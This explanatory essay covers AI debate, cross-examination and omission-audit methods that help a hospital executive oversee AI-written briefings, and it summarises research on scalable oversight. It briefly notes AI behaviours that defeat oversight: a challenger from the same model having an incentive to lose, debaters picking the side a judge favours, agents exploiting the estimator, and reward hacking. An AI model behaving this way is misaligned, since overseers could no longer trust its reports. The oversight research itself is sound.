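Beniers and colleagues add that once the defender has found good evidence, the critic can at best bring the decision back to the status quo, so it keeps searching only if it is also rewarded for that outcome. Having the advocates search one after the other makes such rewards cheaper, but it slows the decision or reduces how much information they find.

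AI systems don't earn wages, but developers reward them during training, so an agent rewarded only for finding faults might read further than the agents in OverclaimBench did. This is a guess, because the models behind this argument describe people, and nobody in this line of work tested AI agents.

### When a rival leads to less disclosure

Competition can also make the parties reveal less. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two drug companies can each reveal which consumers their drug works well for. Each drug works well for a random 20% of consumers. Half of all consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. The table shows the share of consumers who buy from each company.

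| | Company B hides | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A hides | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Each company sells more by hiding facts about its own drug, whatever its rival does. Both therefore hide them, although both would sell more if both revealed them. If each company can also publish facts about the other's drug, each gains by exposing its rival, and consumers can learn about both drugs. So the hospital's critic needs access to the defender's evidence as well as its own. If the critic could read only patients' complaints while the defender kept the software's logs, the logs would go unexamined.

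*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies parties who hold separate pieces of evidence, and may have none. If showing and hiding evidence are both free, each party discloses the same evidence it would without a rival. If showing evidence is costly, a rival makes each party disclose less, even when the two want opposite things. A party with a mildly helpful item expects the rival's evidence to move the principal toward the truth anyway, so it has less reason to bear the cost of showing the item. The principal can then be worse off than with one party. If hiding evidence is costly, a rival makes each party disclose more, because the rival's evidence is likely to undo some of what a party gains by hiding a bad item.

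Limited space on a one-page briefing may discourage the advocates from showing evidence, since every item pushes out another. The hospital group can reduce this problem by letting them attach a list of report numbers that takes up no room on the page. It can also discourage them from hiding evidence by having staff check some of the reports they did not use and replacing a system that withheld a material one.

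### Nines and fours

Two honest advocates with equal space can still mislead a reader badly. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, show this with an example in which each advocate has a large pool of evidence. In both pools, a fifth of the items are 9s and the rest are 4s, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants the reader's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. The reader averages whatever is on the page.

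If each advocate can fill half the page with its best items, one half will be all 9s and the other all 4s. The reader will then see an average of 6.5, even if only one item in a hundred is a 9, because the page doesn't show how rare the 9s are.

Cao and Sun instead propose giving every item its own slot before anyone knows what it contains. An advocate can leave a slot blank but can't use it for something else. If each advocate has 100 items, of which 20 are nines and 80 are fours, the one who wants a high estimate shows the nines and leaves 80 slots blank, since a four would pull the average down. The one who wants a low estimate shows the fours and leaves 20 slots blank.

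| Rule | Share of 9s on the page | Share of 4s on the page | Reader's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both advocates show everything | 20% | 80% | 5 |
| Each fills its half with its best items | 50% | 50% | 6.5 |
| A blank slot stays blank | 20% | 80% | 5 |

The fixed slots work because deviations above an average always balance those below it. Here a fifth of the items are 4 above the average and four-fifths are 1 below it, and 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. Each advocate shows the items on its own side, and their effects cancel. This holds for lopsided distributions too, as long as both pools come from the same distribution and each side gets half the slots. If one side's pool contains larger favorable deviations, that side should get less than half.

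The reader's estimate is less precise because half the evidence stays hidden. By Cao and Sun's formula, its variance in this example is 36% higher than with full disclosure, about the same increase as if a quarter of the items had been discarded at random.

To apply this, the hospital group could have ordinary software pick 14 operations at random each week and assign seven to each advocate. If one operation in seven goes wrong because of scheduling, the critic will on average have one bad operation to show, and the defender will have six good ones. If the advocates chose their own cases, the chief executive would read about seven failures and seven successes every week, however well the scheduling was working. A random sample of 14 would usually miss a rare disaster, so the critic also needs space to describe the worst case it found and state how many operations it looked through.

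The model makes the strong assumptions that the advocates want exactly opposite things, and that each controls its own pool and knows what is in the other's. It also assumes that they can't invent an item, split one into several or swap in a better one, and that the reader takes what is on the page at face value and ignores the blanks. If readers instead fill the blanks with their prior beliefs, those beliefs continue to affect the estimate, and no division of the slots may be able to correct for them. Cao and Sun cite experiments, including those by Farina and colleagues, in which readers made too little allowance for selection, but they acknowledge that this is a weaker finding than readers making no allowance at all.

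### Experiments with AI debaters

Researchers have tested opposing cases mainly as a way for people or weaker AI systems to supervise stronger AI systems. In an *AI debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Researchers usually compare debate with a setup in which a single model argues for one answer, which may be wrong, while the judge asks it questions.

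Two early experiments resemble selective reporting. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge could not, so the judge learned about the source pool from the debaters. Judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single advocate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that in Michael and colleagues' single-advocate sessions, many of the human judges' errors arose because the advocate had obscured the relevant evidence. An opposing debater would have had good reason to quote that evidence.

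Later results were mixed. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker AI judges problems in which the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the explanation may be that debate can both bring out facts the judge doesn't have and help the judge reason about facts it already has. The evidence for the first is stronger. A chief executive who could read all 1,000 incident reports but has only ten minutes is effectively in the position of the judge who can't see the text. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as whether the debaters had to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

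*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on reasoning tasks. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models, where the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own after hearing from the critic.

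Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so a principal with little time can read one case and one reply and skip the rest.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people as well as models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and then picked again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words. The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

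| Judge | Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but a single advocate did not. Among the AI judges in the table, GPT-5.2 improved and the small Gemma model became much worse. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse, but that drop could be due to chance. A principal who wants to save time by letting a cheaper model judge the debate should test that model first.

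The improvement for people is real but modest. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, a net gain of 15. Their final score is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The experiment shows that opposing cases can correct mistaken beliefs, but it doesn't test whether they bring out omitted items, because the debaters had no hidden documents to draw on.

When Carro and colleagues counted several people's separate answers as votes, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve the results further. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for everyone in those groups. Board members could therefore record a verdict and a confidence rating before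 they start talking, and ask for more evidence when few of them are confident.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

An AI critic usually opposes the defender because someone told it to, but research on human groups suggests that sincere disagreement works better than assigned opposition. In experiments that the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published in 2001, people came up with more original solutions when they faced sincere disagreement than when they faced a devil's advocate. In some cases, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. In a 2002 study by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups choosing what to read before a business decision tended to pick material that supported their preference, and real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than an appointed devil's advocate did.

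An appointed critic can still be better than none. A 1990 meta-analysis by Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with a single expert's recommendation.

Sincere dissenters, however, may withhold evidence that weakens their case. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the principal but starts from a different opinion. As the difference of opinion grows, the adviser searches harder for evidence but passes on less of it. An adviser who is sure the software is dangerous will read every report and may keep quiet about the reassuring ones. This is a reason to have a sincere advocate on each side.

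Language models also seem to argue differently depending on whether they agree with the position they are defending. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded four models' answers to moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, then had the models debate before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended their own answers. But when another model compared individual arguments, it rated those made against the debaters' own answers as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. When the debaters were given a description of the judge and could choose a side, they tended to choose the one the judge was likely to favor.

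The hospital group can apply these findings without determining what a model believes. It can ask several systems whether the software should do more scheduling, then pick two that disagree and have each argue its own answer. It should not tell them what the chief executive thinks. It should have them write at the same time, because the second speaker had an advantage in the same experiments when the debaters took turns.

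### False balance

Presenting opposing cases at equal length can make a settled question look open. The psychologist Derek Koehler found in 2016 that showing people how many economists were on each side of an issue did not fully prevent this effect. They perceived the consensus less clearly if they also read one comment from each side.

Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, show how a similar bias can arise in court, where both sides have the same evidence and offer competing interpretations of it. In their model, a judge who can't perfectly tell which interpretation fits better chooses the plaintiff's with probability

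P = L_P^λ / (L_P^λ + L_D^λ)

where L_P and L_D measure how well the plaintiff's and the defendant's interpretations fit the evidence, and λ measures how well the judge can tell the difference. If one interpretation fits four times as well as the other, a judge with a λ of 1 still picks the worse one 20% of the time. A judge with a λ of 2 does so 6% of the time. Since weak cases sometimes win, both sides have a reason to exaggerate, and on average the decisions lean toward the side with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The lean disappears as the judge becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates.

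Fixed slots reduce the problem because a side with little evidence leaves most of its space blank. Letting the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, is another remedy. If the hospital's critic reads everything and has no serious objection, the chief executive should see one case and a sentence saying so, rather than a second column of forced objections.

### Options and facts without an advocate

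Many decisions have more than two sides. The chief executive could expand the software, cut it back, buy a different system or return the work to the booking office. A defender and a critic of the current software might both fail to mention the booking office's strengths. Milgrom and Roberts' reasoning extends to such cases if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the principal to know it. The group can therefore appoint an advocate for each serious option and let all of them use the whole source pool, so that each can expose the weaknesses in the others' cases. But Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that no party can drown out the rest with useless messages, and four advocates can unintentionally drown each other out when the reader is busy.

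Two advocates may also leave out the same item because it helps neither. Emons and Fluet (2020) modeled a dispute in which presenting evidence is costly, and found that neither party presents any when it is close to what the arbiter already expects. This omission does little harm, because the evidence would hardly have changed the decision. It is more worrying when an item is left out because it hurts both sides. For example, a report that staff on several wards have stopped recording delays would undermine both the defender's claim that delays are rare and the critic's figures on when they happen, so both may prefer to omit it. Neither case would include items unrelated to the dispute either, such as an outbreak of infections when the dispute is about scheduling. Opposing cases can therefore supplement a general briefing but not replace it, and somebody still has to look for material items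 that neither advocate used.

### When the better arguer is wrong

A debate helps the principal only if it is easier to argue for the truth than against it. AI systems are now very good at arguing for whichever side they are on. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change participants' minds about British political issues in written conversations. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, including former world champions.

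Much of the advantage came from volume. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. The conversations had no opposing persuader, so they show what one skilled advocate can do alone, not who would win a debate.

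The hospital group can set a strict word limit for both sides so that neither gains an advantage by writing more. It should also use equally capable models, since a weak critic would make the defender's case look better than it is. As with summarizers, two comparable models from different developers are better than two copies of the same model.

Penalizing false claims also helps. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, modeled sources that can misreport the facts but lose more the larger the distortion. Adding a source with the opposite bias improves the reader's decisions if that source loses enough by misreporting. If it loses little, it may add as much distortion as it removes, and a sufficiently skeptical reader can do better with one source. The group can increase an advocate's losses from misreporting by having software compare every quotation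 with the incident report it came from and showing the chief executive which advocate got more of them wrong.

### Who sets the question

In the experiments with Elasky's and Carro's debaters, the researchers supplied the problems or statements for debate. In an office, whoever chooses the question also decides which facts the advocates will look for. If the reporter asks "Has the software reduced the average delay?", both advocates will discuss averages, and an honest critic may have to concede. If the reporter asks "Has any patient come to harm because of the software?", they will consult different reports. A reporter that chooses the questions can therefore report selectively even if both advocates are scrupulous.

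Before the week's reports come in, the chief executive can take this choice away from the reporter by writing a few standing questions, each tied to a decision they expect to make. Staff who file incident reports could add a question when they notice something new. The critic could also have one line each week, short enough to read in a few seconds, to say that the debate was about the wrong question and name a better one.

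## Narrowing a dispute to one item the principal can check

After reading two opposing pages, the chief executive still has to decide which side is right about 1,000 incident reports they haven't read. The hospital group can make that decision much easier by having the two AI systems narrow their disagreement to a single report, which the chief executive then reads.

This approach suits omissions because showing that a briefing is incomplete takes much less checking than showing that it is complete. To verify "Nothing material is missing," someone would have to go through the whole source pool. But the chief executive can check the claim "Report 437 is material and missing" in about two minutes by reading the report and then looking for it in the briefing.

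### One account, one challenge

Researchers call the procedure *cross-examination*. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe how they developed it for AI debates at OpenAI in late 2019. It originally meant questioning a saved copy of a debater that had not seen the rest of the argument, so that the debater couldn't later change what it had meant. In the version that matters here, one system commits to a full account, a second points to a single alleged fault, and the judge checks only that. For the hospital briefing, it could work like this:

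1. Along with the briefing, the reporter writes a list with one line for each of the 1,000 reports. The line either identifies the sentence in the briefing that conveys the report or reads "not material".
2. Ordinary software locks the list.
3. A second system, the challenger, reads the briefing, the list and all the reports. It names one line that it considers false, or none.
4. The chief executive reads that line and that report, and decides who is right.

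Suppose line 437 reads "not material", but the report describes a patient who waited four hours for emergency surgery because the scheduling software had double-booked the operating room. The challenger wins. Without the locked list, the reporter could have replied that the phrase "some delays in surgery" already covered the case.

Identifying one report among many takes little information. Each answer to "Is it in the first half of those that remain?" halves the possibilities, so ten yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one report out of 1,000 (2¹⁰ is 1,024). Twenty are enough for a million.

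### Why the judge can read so little

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, turn this observation into a general theory. They define the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no values, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict whenever the side that is right argues well. The bits can come from the evidence or from the debate, which may be extremely long. If a circuit can answer the question, they prove that

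debate query complexity ≤ log₂(number of gates in the circuit) + 3

A circuit is a network of simple components called gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

In a small example, the pool has four reports and the question is "Is a material report missing?" The answer depends on whether each report is material and whether the briefing leaves it out. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Report 3 is the only omission, but the reporter claims there are none, so the reporter has to give 0 as the output of gate 7.

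| Gate | Inputs | True output | Reporter's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report 1: material (1) AND left out (0) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Report 2: material (0) AND left out (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Report 3: material (1) AND left out (1) | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Report 4: material (0) AND left out (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Gate 1 OR gate 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Gate 3 OR gate 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Gate 5 OR gate 6 | 1 | 0 |

If the reporter lied only about gate 7, that gate would contradict gate 6. It could lie about gate 6 as well, but then gate 6 would contradict gate 3. If it also lied about gate 3, that gate's output would contradict its inputs, which are facts about report 3. Any false final answer therefore leaves at least one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The challenger names that gate, and the judge checks it. If the reporter's account is true, every output follows from its inputs, and the challenger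 has no faulty gate to name.

The judge reads six bits: three for the gate's number, one for the output the reporter gave, and two for the inputs. This saves little when the pool contains only eight facts. But a circuit for 1,000 reports needs 1,000 AND gates and 999 OR gates, so the judge reads 11 bits for the gate's number and 3 for its output and inputs, a total of 14 instead of 2,000.

The judge can't read many fewer bits than this. A judge who reads nine bits, choosing each one based on those already read, can reach at most 511 different places across all possible debates. The judge could therefore never check some of the 1,000 reports, and a reporter could safely hide an omission in one of them.

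The paper's main result applies to far more than lists of reports. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) had shown that debate between perfect players can settle a very large class of questions, roughly those a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for all these questions, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. They treat the judge's own deliberation as a circuit. One side writes out every step, and the other names a faulty one. They give a figure of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits, ignoring a constant factor. If the deliberation took as many steps as the square of the input's length, the formula would give 43 bits, which is still a small number.

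However, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much of a chief executive's time a check takes. Software can instantly look up the gate number and the reporter's answer, but somebody has to read report 3 to decide whether it is material. That takes a minute or more, even though the answer is only one bit.

### What the honest side has to compute

The proofs in *Debate is efficient with your time* assume debaters with unlimited computing power. An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), addressed how much computing the debaters need. In *doubly-efficient* debate, the honest side needs only slightly more computing than it would take to do the task once, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the task. In the hospital example, the challenger has to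 read and assess 1,000 reports, the same work that the reporter's job requires.

In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks an AI system to combine studies on whether caffeine helps students learn and to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. The system excludes a study and estimates a 75% chance that a person would agree it is flawed. If a second system challenges the exclusion, human raters examine that one study. The exclusion stands if about three-quarters of them see the flaw. A reporter preparing a briefing could treat borderline incidents the same way, by estimating what share of senior nurses would call each one immaterial.

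The number of raters needed doesn't depend on the number of studies, but it can still be large. It depends on K, which measures how strongly the final answer responds to small shifts in people's judgments. When K is 1, the formula in the proof requires about 20 million opinions on the disputed study. The theorem describes how the number of opinions needed scales, but it doesn't show that a panel of five nurses would be accurate.

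### Doing without a challenger

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of them truthful, which may be unrealistic. In one of their alternatives, a single system sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of its whole list, so that it can't alter the list undetected. It also proves cryptographically that its conclusion follows from the list. The judge then asks to see a few randomly chosen lines and checks them.

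This works if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning it would hold even if a small fraction ε of the underlying judgments were wrong. The judge checks 2/ε lines. If ε is 5%, the judge checks 40 lines, and a list with more than 5% of its lines wrong would pass at most 13% of the time. "Most of this week's incidents were minor" could well be robust, but "Nothing material is missing" is not, because one wrong line makes it false. For a list of 1,000 lines, ε would have to be below 0.1%, which would mean more than 2,000 checks.

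Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-system method can work for every question that depends on outside judgments, so a cleverer protocol could not remove this obstacle in general. With a single system, the judge has to check every judgment if any one of them could change the answer. A challenger helps with these questions because it does the searching for the judge.

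Chen and colleagues also have a method that needs only one check and no robustness, if the judgments follow a sufficiently simple algebraic formula. The judge tests the formula at a random point, which may not correspond to any real report. This could suit a database already encoded in this form, but a chief executive can't assess an incident that doesn't exist.

### When the challenger finds nothing

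These guarantees hold only if the challenger has read the whole pool, tries to win and can find the fault. A real challenger may skip reports, as the agents in OverclaimBench skipped files. If it runs on the same model as the scheduling software, it may have an incentive to lose. A week without a challenge is therefore reassuring only if the challenger usually finds omissions, and the hospital group would have to test whether it does.

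Choosing the challenger involves a trade-off. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Irving wrote that the second system has to know what the first one knows. He suggested making the two similar and letting the second see the first one's reasoning, since a stronger or very different model could make arguments its opponent can't answer. But similar models are more likely to share blind spots. The hospital group could run two challengers, one a copy of the reporter with access to its notes and one from another developer, and allow each one challenge.

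A successful challenge proves that the briefing is incomplete, but not how much is missing. The original hospital briefing had six omissions, and naming one leaves the other five hidden. If the reporter corrected the briefing after each challenge, the chief executive would need 12 minutes to judge all six, which is more than their attention budget. Rejecting the briefing after the first successful challenge and having staff go through the list would be quicker.

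### Ten minor incidents

Some omissions matter only in combination. Suppose ten patients each waited an extra 20 minutes for surgery, all in the same operating room in the week after a software update. Together, the ten reports of these delays are evidence that the update went wrong. But each report is immaterial by itself, so the reporter can correctly list each one as immaterial, and a challenger who named any one of them would lose.

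Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a similar problem from their experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater could mislead using only true claims, and the opponent could not object because the rules required disputing one of the claims. They fixed this by letting the opponent dispute whether the claims together supported the answer.

The reporter's list could likewise end with the line "Taken together, the reports left out would not change any decision." The challenger can dispute that line by naming the ten reports and saying what they have in common. The reporter may then pick the one that fits that description least, and the chief executive reads only that report.

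Even if all ten reports fit the pattern, the chief executive still has to decide whether it means anything, and can't do that by checking a single report. A determined challenger can always find ten reports out of 1,000 that have something in common. The challenge should therefore include a comparison, such as the number of similar delays in each of the previous ten weeks, which ordinary software can count.

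Such a challenge is still short to state, since 78 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any group of ten reports. Finding the right group is much harder, because there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups. A challenger can't try them all, so they have to know what kinds of pattern to look for.

### A judge who is sometimes wrong

Cross-examination makes the verdict depend on one judgment and lets the AI systems choose which one. If the chief executive misjudged 5% of reports, they would wrongly consider about 49 of the 980 immaterial reports material. A challenger that could predict which ones could defeat a perfect briefing every week. A reporter with the same skill could omit the material reports that the chief executive would wrongly dismiss.

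So it isn't enough for the judge to be right about most reports. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves open whether debate can work if the judge is wrong about some limited set of questions. Experiments also suggest that the judge needs a certain level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only AI judges above a threshold.

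A written standard would make the hospital's judge more reliable. If it counts any incident in which a patient needed extra treatment as material, many disputes become questions of fact. For the rest, a second person could rule independently before seeing the chief executive's answer.

### Faults that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano also found a problem they couldn't fix, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater can often break a false claim into steps so that both sides know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can tell where.

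A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test proves that the number is not prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but has to guess which. If the debaters keep splitting the range, the honest one has to keep guessing, and will almost certainly end up disputing a claim that is true.

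The judge can't simply distrust a long argument when the opponent can't name a mistake in it, because a dishonest opponent can respond to a sound argument in the same way. In the physics problems that Barnes and Christiano studied, honest arguments could also have dozens of steps. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

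Something similar could happen with the hospital briefing. Suppose the challenger has learned from years of reports that a week with this mix of fevers and repeat operations nearly always includes a serious infection that staff recorded as something else. Identifying the patient would mean comparing hundreds of reports with long medical records, which neither system has done. The challenger has good reason to think one of the "not material" lines is wrong, but it can't name the line or show the chief executive the experience behind its suspicion.

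This problem affects ordinary omissions less, because a challenger can assess 1,000 short reports one by one. Barnes and Christiano accept that debate can work when an argument is small enough to search this way, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to overturn it. The problem becomes serious when it takes a lot of work to tell whether even one report is material.

### Making the reporter find the mistake

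Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond by changing who has to locate the mistake. In simplified form, their protocol works as follows:

1. The *prover*, here the reporter, breaks its claim into parts.
2. The *estimator*, here the challenger, gives the probability that each part is true and states how the parts depend on one another.
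3. The prover picks one part and declares the estimate too high, too low or about right.
4. The two repeat the process with that part until a person can judge what remains. The prover gains points in proportion to the estimator's error if it got the direction right, and loses points if it got the direction wrong.

Suppose the reporter divides the reports it left out into four batches and claims that none contains a hidden infection. The challenger believes that exactly one does but doesn't know which, so it gives each batch a 75% chance of being clean. The reporter, which doesn't know either, picks a batch and declares 75% too low. Three times out of four the batch is clean and the reporter gains 0.25 points. Otherwise it loses 0.75, so on average it gains nothing. The challenger has rejected the overall claim without naming the bad batch.

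Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can always find probabilities good enough to keep a dishonest prover from profiting. This holds only if each claim has few parts, because their bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each extra part.

An honest prover needs a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small errors in the parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. The claim that most studies favor the drug therefore has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

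"Nothing material is missing" is about as unstable as a claim can be, since one wrong part makes it false. If the systems halve a list of 1,000 reports ten times, ρ is 2 at each step, and the theorem guarantees an honest reporter an average of only 1/2,048 of a point for being right. With a signal this weak, training would take something like a thousand debates to teach the system anything. The protocol is better suited to a question such as "Do most of the scheduling complaints describe real delays?"

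The protocol errs toward safety by rejecting sound but unstable arguments rather than accepting unsound ones. But it's unclear how many sound arguments it would reject. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She added that the protocol did not solve her original examples. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

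The theorem describes the best strategies in the game, but training may not lead AI systems to them. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) found in experiments that agents instead learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information. Training with other forms of debate has gone better. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, found that models trained to debate before an AI judge were less prone to exploit its mistakes than a model trained on the judge's ratings alone. The researchers could tell when the judge was wrong because they used mathematics problems with known answers. A hospital group training a challenger on its own incident reports would first need people to work out which ones were material.

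## Using AI to find what a summary omitted

A challenger is useful only if it can find the missing report, and AI systems are much worse at noticing what a text leaves out than what it gets wrong. This limits any *omission audit*, a check of whether the material items in the source pool reached the summary. The hospital group could give an AI auditor the week's 1,000 incident reports and the briefing, and ask, "Is anything important missing?" That question works badly, but the same models do better with a different procedure.

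### Why an absence is hard to notice

Omissions are harder for an auditor to catch than false sentences because they leave no text to compare with the source. The auditor has to think of the missing item before looking for it, without any prompt from the briefing.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) was the first clear measurement of this weakness. It tested 14 language models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, then asking which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A simple text-comparison program could have solved the task. The best model, Gemini-2.5-flash, averaged 71.2 out of 100 on a score that penalizes both overlooking deleted lines and wrongly reporting lines as missing. No model scored above 40 on the software changes.

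Three of the models were far better at finding out-of-place lines the researchers had inserted than lines they had deleted. For inserted lines, they scored around 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on software changes. Their scores for deleted lines were 56.9% lower on average.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier words as it writes the next one. A gap contains no words to draw on. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. An auditor can't do this without already knowing where the omissions are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may struggle to find six omissions among 1,000 reports.

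These models are now old. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 in June 2026, so its scores can't show whether current models have improved. The best recent evidence comes from medicine.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and write the note for the patient's record. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of the errors in such notes. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models' clinical answers. All six models caused some harm by omission, while four caused little harm by what they said. Companies often check scribes' notes with a *judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox and colleagues tested whether judges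 notice omissions.

The researchers first needed notes with a known omission. Doctors' notes could not serve as a standard, because all 98 they examined differed materially from their transcripts, in about seven to 11 places on average. Instead, the researchers had AI models list the facts in each transcript, check the list and repair the doctor's note to match it. They then made 500 pairs, each with a repaired note and a copy containing one planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an addition or alteration in the other 202.

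The researchers tested eight versions of a judge, all based on the same GPT model. They varied whether it checked only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times. They mainly measured how often the judge rated the flawed note below the intact version, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 on additions and alterations, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

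In practice, a judge has no intact version of the same note to compare with, so it has to flag flawed notes without flagging too many good ones. The first two rows below show the judges that best detected omissions when asked for a verdict and when asked for a score. The last two rows show the procedures that worked better.

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
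| Verdict on accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score for accuracy and completeness, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| List the facts, grade them and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts in a single call | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Rewording the question achieved little. The researchers' company already used a judge whose prompt included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered the judge's detection rate from 16.4% to 13.1%, while telling it to report important omissions raised the rate to 25.6%. It flagged 12.1% of intact notes with each of the three wordings. The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. In the main test, the prompts it produced did no better on consultations GEPA had not seen.

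Using a different model helped somewhat. Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted once for a score, flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the intact ones, but it was still much better at spotting additions and alterations. Letting the GPT judge reason for longer also helped, raising its paired result on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a smaller test. Its results on additions and alterations also rose, and the gap between those results and its result on omissions widened.

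### Checking one fact at a time

The procedure that worked replaces one open question with many closed ones. One of the test notes lacked the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. The procedure handles such a note as follows:

1. A model reads the transcript, but not the note, and lists the medically important facts, about 39 per consultation. The allergy is one of them.
2. Another model drops facts that are unsupported, duplicated or unnecessary in a note, which leaves about 38. It grades each as critical, supporting or peripheral. A drug allergy is critical, because a doctor who doesn't know about it might prescribe the drug.
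3. A model checks whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all. It finds no mention of the allergy.
4. Software flags the note because a critical fact is absent, and names the fact.

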